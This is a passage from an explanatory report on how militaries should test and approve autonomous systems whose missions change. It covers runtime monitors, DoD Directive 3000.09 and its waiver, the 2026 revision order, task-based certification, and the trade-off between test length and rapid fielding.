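| Length of each GPS outage, and position error when GPS returns | Test team, after each flight | An outage over 60 seconds, or an error larger than the supplier promised |
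| Alarms and switches to the fallback | Test team, weekly | Alarms in 8 of 100 flight hours, or one failed fallback |
| Images, the software's labels and its confidence | Image analysts and the supplier, monthly | More than 10% of sampled labels are wrong |
| Each time somebody disables the monitor | An office outside the operating unit | A second case with the same cause |
| Region, task and known enemy equipment | Intelligence staff, before each deployment | Anything that the written envelope excludes or omits |

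An outside office should review disabled monitors because the unit that switched one off may have had an urgent reason to do so and may be reluctant to report it.

### Old limits in a new mission

The Department of Defense says runtime assurance supports new missions by keeping a system within its safety and operational constraints. It also admits that defining a multidimensional safety boundary and checking it in real time is "a significant challenge". These statements are compatible for some limits but not others.

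Limits that come from the machine carry over well to new missions. An F-16's wings can bear the same load in any war, which helps explain why the X-62A's safety trips could protect it through so many software changes. Geographic limits need new values, but these are easy to enter. According to the Air Force Test Center, a recent X-62A campaign tested rules that keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users.

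Limits that depend on the task or the enemy are the difficult ones, and they are also the ones a new mission is most likely to change. Until somebody redefines them, the monitor enforces the old limits, so it may interrupt useful work or allow something that used to be harmless but is now dangerous.

The department's claim is strongest for testing. It points out that a reliable monitor lets testers explore more aggressively. Gray told The Air Current that every X-62A test with machine learning carried no more risk than normal F-16 flying. A team could use the same protection to test the surveillance aircraft against a real jammer on a range, with a fallback that doesn't need GPS. The monitor would keep the aircraft from crashing while the team found out whether the aircraft's pictures were still useful.

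## Approving a new use, and how much testing to require first

When a mission falls outside the tested envelope, someone has to decide whether to proceed. In the United States, who decides depends first on whether the system is armed.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve such a system before formal development. The system needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. These officials must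 then verify, among other things, that tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions, and have shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover the surveillance aircraft or the driverless supply truck. It also excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided ones, so the GBU-12 seems to fall outside it too. Other weapons need testing under the directive but no senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery in automatic mode probably belongs in the second group. The senior review would therefore not have covered most of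 the best-known changes of mission.

Fitting a missile to the surveillance aircraft would change its legal position. If an operator chose each target, the aircraft would need testing under the directive. If its software chose the targets, it would normally need the senior review as well.

### Changed software and changed missions

After a weapon's first operational tests, any further change to it must undergo appropriate testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. Each "new or revised operating state" must get additional tests, as DOT&E directs. An operating state is a variable or set of variables describing the system's status, so this rule concerns changes in the machine itself. A software update that adds a mode for navigating without GPS would create a new state, but sending the machine to a jammed region with its software unchanged might not.

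A separate rule requires the service that owns the weapon to arrange monitoring that identifies when changes in "the system design or operational environment" call for more testing. A jammer counts as such a change. But the rule's stated purpose is to give confidence that the weapon will keep avoiding unintended engagements and resisting interference by unauthorized parties. A weapon could do both and still be useless in the new place.

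As these two rules show, the directive handles retesting better for changed software than for changed missions. A comparison of its provisions shows that this is not true of the directive as a whole.

| Provision | What triggers it | Does it cover an unchanged weapon on a new mission? |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting | A change to the system, or a new or revised operating state | Probably not |
| Monitoring by the owning service | A change in design or operational environment | Yes for new surroundings, doubtful for a new task |
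| Check before fielding that monitoring is in place | A change in environment, data inputs or use | Yes |
| New senior review | A modified version with substantially different algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures | Unclear |
| Duty of combatant commanders | Use that is inconsistent with the weapon's design, testing, training or approval | Yes |

Four of the five differences that can trigger a new senior review concern the mission rather than the software. But the provision applies to "modified versions" and variants of approved weapons, so an official who wants to avoid a second review can argue that it doesn't cover an unchanged weapon. Others can reply that the earlier approval doesn't extend to a new mission outside its scope. The wording allows both readings, though the second fits the purpose better. The directive also doesn't define "substantially".

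The commanders' duty is the strongest protection because it applies to how people use a weapon, not only to how engineers change it. Its weakness is that commanders must judge for themselves whether a use is consistent with the testing, which they can do only if somebody has told them what the testing covered.

Some weapons can change category without any engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although operators in the field still make the final decision to strike. If a commander dropped that step, the drone would become an autonomous weapon with no change to its software. The directive clearly forbids commanders to let an exempt weapon be "employed or modified" outside the exemptions without specific approval.

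A mission can also change during a single flight. In another of Just Security's examples, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive doesn't settle whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one.

### The waiver

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also notes. The waiver covers the section on senior review and the paragraph that requires it, but not the section on testing or the duties of commanders, so on paper testing is still required when the review is waived.

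The deputy secretary can waive the only section that requires confirming that somebody is monitoring for changes in "use." The monitoring rule that still applies after a waiver refers to design and operational environment. The waiver therefore removes the provision that most directly addresses new tasks, even though a weapon fielded in a hurry is probably more likely than most to be given a new task.

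Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The act sets no maximum duration, and the weapon may have been in combat for a month before the committees learn of the waiver.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

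In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No revised text appears to have been made public by early December, so the January 2023 wording is the latest available. The Pentagon may have made changes without publishing them, though according to the Congressional Research Service, the law requires it to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days.

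The memorandum gives some idea of what the revision may contain. It tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to carry out rigorous testing. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive has a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Annual revision could help with mission evolution if the reviewers look at how forces have used their systems during the year, as well as at what new models can do.

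One passage directly relevant to the operational envelope tells agencies to choose AI that is "optimized for their intended use." Two sentences later, it tells them to make customized or internally developed AI available for multiple missions where possible. The second instruction makes mission evolution a policy, but the passage doesn't specify who should retest the software for its second mission.

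The other passage defines robustness as maintaining "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions. This aim is sensible, but testers can't check it until somebody specifies the level and the conditions, and once conditions have been specified and tested, they are close to becoming intended ones. The definition could support exploratory tests just past the limits, which help when a mission changes, but it could also let a supplier call a product robust without listing any limits.

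Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, objected to the deadline within a week. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) warned that any update significantly reducing safeguards risked friendly fire and harm to civilians, and asked how the department would prevent both. Meanwhile, the Senate Armed Services Committee worked on making parts of the directive law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the committee's draft defense bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase already in the directive.

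That phrase is deliberately flexible. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper which states that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and operational contexts. British policy on military AI, which includes a set of rules called JSP 936, similarly calls for "context-appropriate human involvement". Under either standard, a change of mission should prompt a fresh decision about the human role even if the machine stays the same, as it should have for the Patriot crews of 2003. Neither standard specifies how many test flights a new mission needs.

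### Who would do the testing

For unarmed systems, the more useful American document is DoD Manual 5000.101, which requires testers to define the operational space and gather evidence across it. For the surveillance aircraft, testers would have to redefine that space to include the strength and duration of the jamming, then find out whether operators can predict what the aircraft will do under those conditions. The manual can't provide the staff for this work.

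DOT&E, whose directions determine which changes to a weapon need new tests, has shrunk since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut from 94 staff to about 45 in May 2025. The cut could reduce redundant testing, as the order's supporters hoped, but a small office can easily leave reviews of mission changes undone because nobody schedules them years ahead.

There are signs of a similar shortage at the Pentagon's AI oversight office. A GAO audit found the office 70% understaffed and nearly half of its plan for responsible AI unfinished, according to *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), an article on the small news site Bureaucracy Times. The office's main coordinating council had also gone months without meeting.

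The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities". Under the directive, the services generally develop and test weapons while combatant commanders use them, although Special Operations Command already does both. If the new command also did both, its testers would probably hear about a new mission early, unlike the Patriot's engineers in 1991. But they would also be working for the commander who wanted the new use approved.

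### Certifying one task at a time

If an aircraft has a single approval for "surveillance", a commander can only use it or leave it behind when the mission changes. Task-based certification gives commanders more choices by approving a system for specific tasks in specific conditions, then widening the approval as evidence grows. Many countries license drivers this way, with separate tests for cars, lorries and buses.

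To approve a new use, the approving authority can break the mission into tasks and list the conditions for each. It then decides how much evidence each task needs, based on how serious a failure would be. The aircraft may perform the tasks that have enough evidence while testers work on the others. If a failure occurs in service, the authority can narrow the approval again. The entries below are invented.

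| Task | Conditions | Evidence required | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph an area for analysts | GPS available or brief outages | 29 flights without a serious failure | Approved |
| Photograph an area for analysts, without locations | GPS jammed for up to 10 minutes | 29 flights without a serious failure | No test flights yet |
| Report locations to a partner system that may fire on them | GPS available | 299 flights without a serious failure | Approved |
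| Report locations to a partner system that may fire on them | GPS jammed | 299 flights without a serious failure | Refused until the aircraft has another way to navigate |

The second row might be the most valuable to the commander, because by giving up precise locations, the unit could get some use out of the aircraft in the new conflict long before engineers solved the navigation problem. The commander would not see that option if the mission were approved only as a whole.

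The method has weaknesses. Two separate approvals don't amount to approval for the combination, because an aircraft that can follow a vehicle and can cope with a brief outage may fail when it has to do both at once. Experience within an approval is weak evidence for widening it, just as ten years of driving only by day doesn't show that a driver can drive at night. The approval will therefore never widen unless somebody pays for tests beyond it. And if the list runs to 200 tasks, crews won't remember what their aircraft is approved to do.

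### A one-page statement of limits

Commanders don't have time to read an assurance case, but they need its main conclusions. A single page could sort conditions into tested, untested and known to cause failure. This example for the surveillance aircraft uses the invented figures from earlier sections.

| Status | Conditions | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | GPS available, wind up to 25 knots, visibility above 3 km | About 1 flight in 100 fails to deliver usable pictures with accurate locations |
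| Tested | GPS outages of up to 60 seconds, no hard turns | About 1 flight in 10 fails. Do not pass locations to the partner system after the first 40 seconds of an outage |
| Untested | GPS outages of 60 to 140 seconds | Calculated position error of 9 to 50 metres |
| Untested | Busy airspace; local vehicles and terrain; smoke; hard turns during an outage | No figures. The failure rates above do not apply |
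| Known to fail | GPS outages of more than 140 seconds | Calculated position error above 50 metres, reaching 900 metres after 10 minutes. Pictures may still be useful, but locations are not |
| Known to fail | Slowly shifting false GPS signals | The aircraft can fly off course without an alarm |
| Validity | Original navigation unit and software | Expires after 30 days, after any software change, or when the enemy uses a new kind of jamming |
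| Contact | Head of the aircraft's test team | Report any failure that this page does not predict |

The entries under "known to fail" are calculated, since the aircraft has never flown through a long outage. A strict record of test results would list them as "untested". That would be accurate but much less helpful, because a commander might be tempted to try, and the navigation equations leave little doubt that the aircraft would fail. The page should still mark these entries as calculated so that nobody mistakes them for measurements.

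The untested rows need the most care because a commander may read an empty space as permission, while a cautious staff officer may read it as a ban. A workable rule would let commanders accept an untested condition when the risk falls mainly on their own equipment, as when an aircraft might be lost over an empty field. It would require them to ask a higher authority when a failure could injure people, as when a partner's missile might be sent to the wrong house.

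### The dispute over speed

Supporters of faster approval argue that the enemy can adapt before testing is finished. Their best-known figures concern Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the shell was 70% effective at hitting targets when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% effective six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. On those figures, the average number of shells needed for each hit rose from about 1.4 to about 17. The Washington Post, citing Ukrainian assessments, reported a similar fall in effectiveness, to below 10%, but over months.

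The Pentagon makes the same argument about weapons for shooting down drones. A spokesperson for its counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, 2026). A further memo in November aimed to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding such weapons (Vincent, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, 2026).

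Excalibur shows that conditions can change within weeks. It is weaker evidence that testing was the obstacle, since the shell was already in use and its record became outdated because the enemy adapted. Faster approval would not have restored its accuracy. The crews needed to learn quickly that the old hit rate no longer held, and that takes very few shots. Suppose a unit fires five shells at a test target and treats one hit or none as a warning. It will get a false warning about 3% of the time if the true hit rate is still 70%, and a correct warning about 97% of the time if the rate has fallen to 6%.

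Showing that a system is reliable takes far longer than finding out that it has collapsed. Under the zero-failure rule, the surveillance aircraft must complete 29 flights without a failure to support a claim that it fails less than 10% of the time, and 299 to support a claim of less than 1%. At three flights a day, those take 10 days and 100 days. If the enemy changes its jamming every six weeks, the conditions being tested would disappear before the longer program ended. Four aircraft could finish it in 25 days if their flights were different enough to count separately. Commanders who insist on very strong evidence may therefore never get it in time, and a system that can kill the wrong people may have to stay out of conditions that change this quickly.

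The opposing argument is that an officer who skips tests to save a month is rarely among the people put at risk. The three airmen killed by Patriot missiles in 2003 had no part in choosing the batteries' threat criteria. Gallego adds that an accident could also hurt the military by leading an ally to restrict or withdraw American access to its bases or airspace. An enemy who understood a hastily fielded system could try to cause such an accident.

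There is little public evidence to settle the dispute. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how long a senior review takes or whether one has ever delayed an urgently needed weapon. The Senate's draft bill would help a little. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that it would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress.

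The Dhahran case supports both longer testing and faster delivery. A longer test of the hurried software change would probably have exposed the error, but the corrected version then took ten days to arrive, and the delay the Army acknowledged was in transport. Testing is only one of the steps that take time, and speeding up the others does not reduce safety.

### A few flights first

An invented calculation shows how a commander might choose between testing and immediate use. Suppose patrols without the aircraft lose one soldier every ten days, and a working aircraft would prevent these losses. The campaign will last 60 days, with three flights a day. One in 20 failed flights sends a strike to the wrong place and kills a bystander. The staff think there is a 90% chance that the aircraft fails on 5% of flights in the new conditions, and a 10% chance that it fails on 60% and protects nobody.

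If the aircraft is bad, its 180 flights will produce 108 failures and about 5.4 deaths. There is a 10% chance that the aircraft is bad, so a test that always identified a bad aircraft would save 0.54 lives on average. Flying 29 tests first would take ten days and result in 0.9 deaths on average, so it would do more harm than good.

Five test flights take less than two days. If the commander rejects the aircraft after two or more failures, this rule will exclude a bad aircraft 91% of the time and a good one about 2% of the time. Testing saves about 0.49 lives on average, but the delay loses 0.15 and the chance of rejecting a good aircraft loses another 0.12. Five flights are better than either 29 or none, and the unit can keep counting failures once the aircraft is in use.

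This result depends on the feared failure rate being very high. If it were 15% instead of 60%, five flights would reveal the problem only about one time in six, and the staff would need a much longer test or closer monitoring in service. The staff's 90% and 10% are also guesses, and people who want to use the aircraft will tend to guess high.

The calculation also treats all deaths as equal, whoever bears the risk. Delay endangers soldiers, whose commander is responsible for them and can change the patrols, while early use endangers bystanders, who don't know that anyone is making this calculation. A commander may reasonably require more evidence before imposing a risk on bystanders than before accepting one for the unit.
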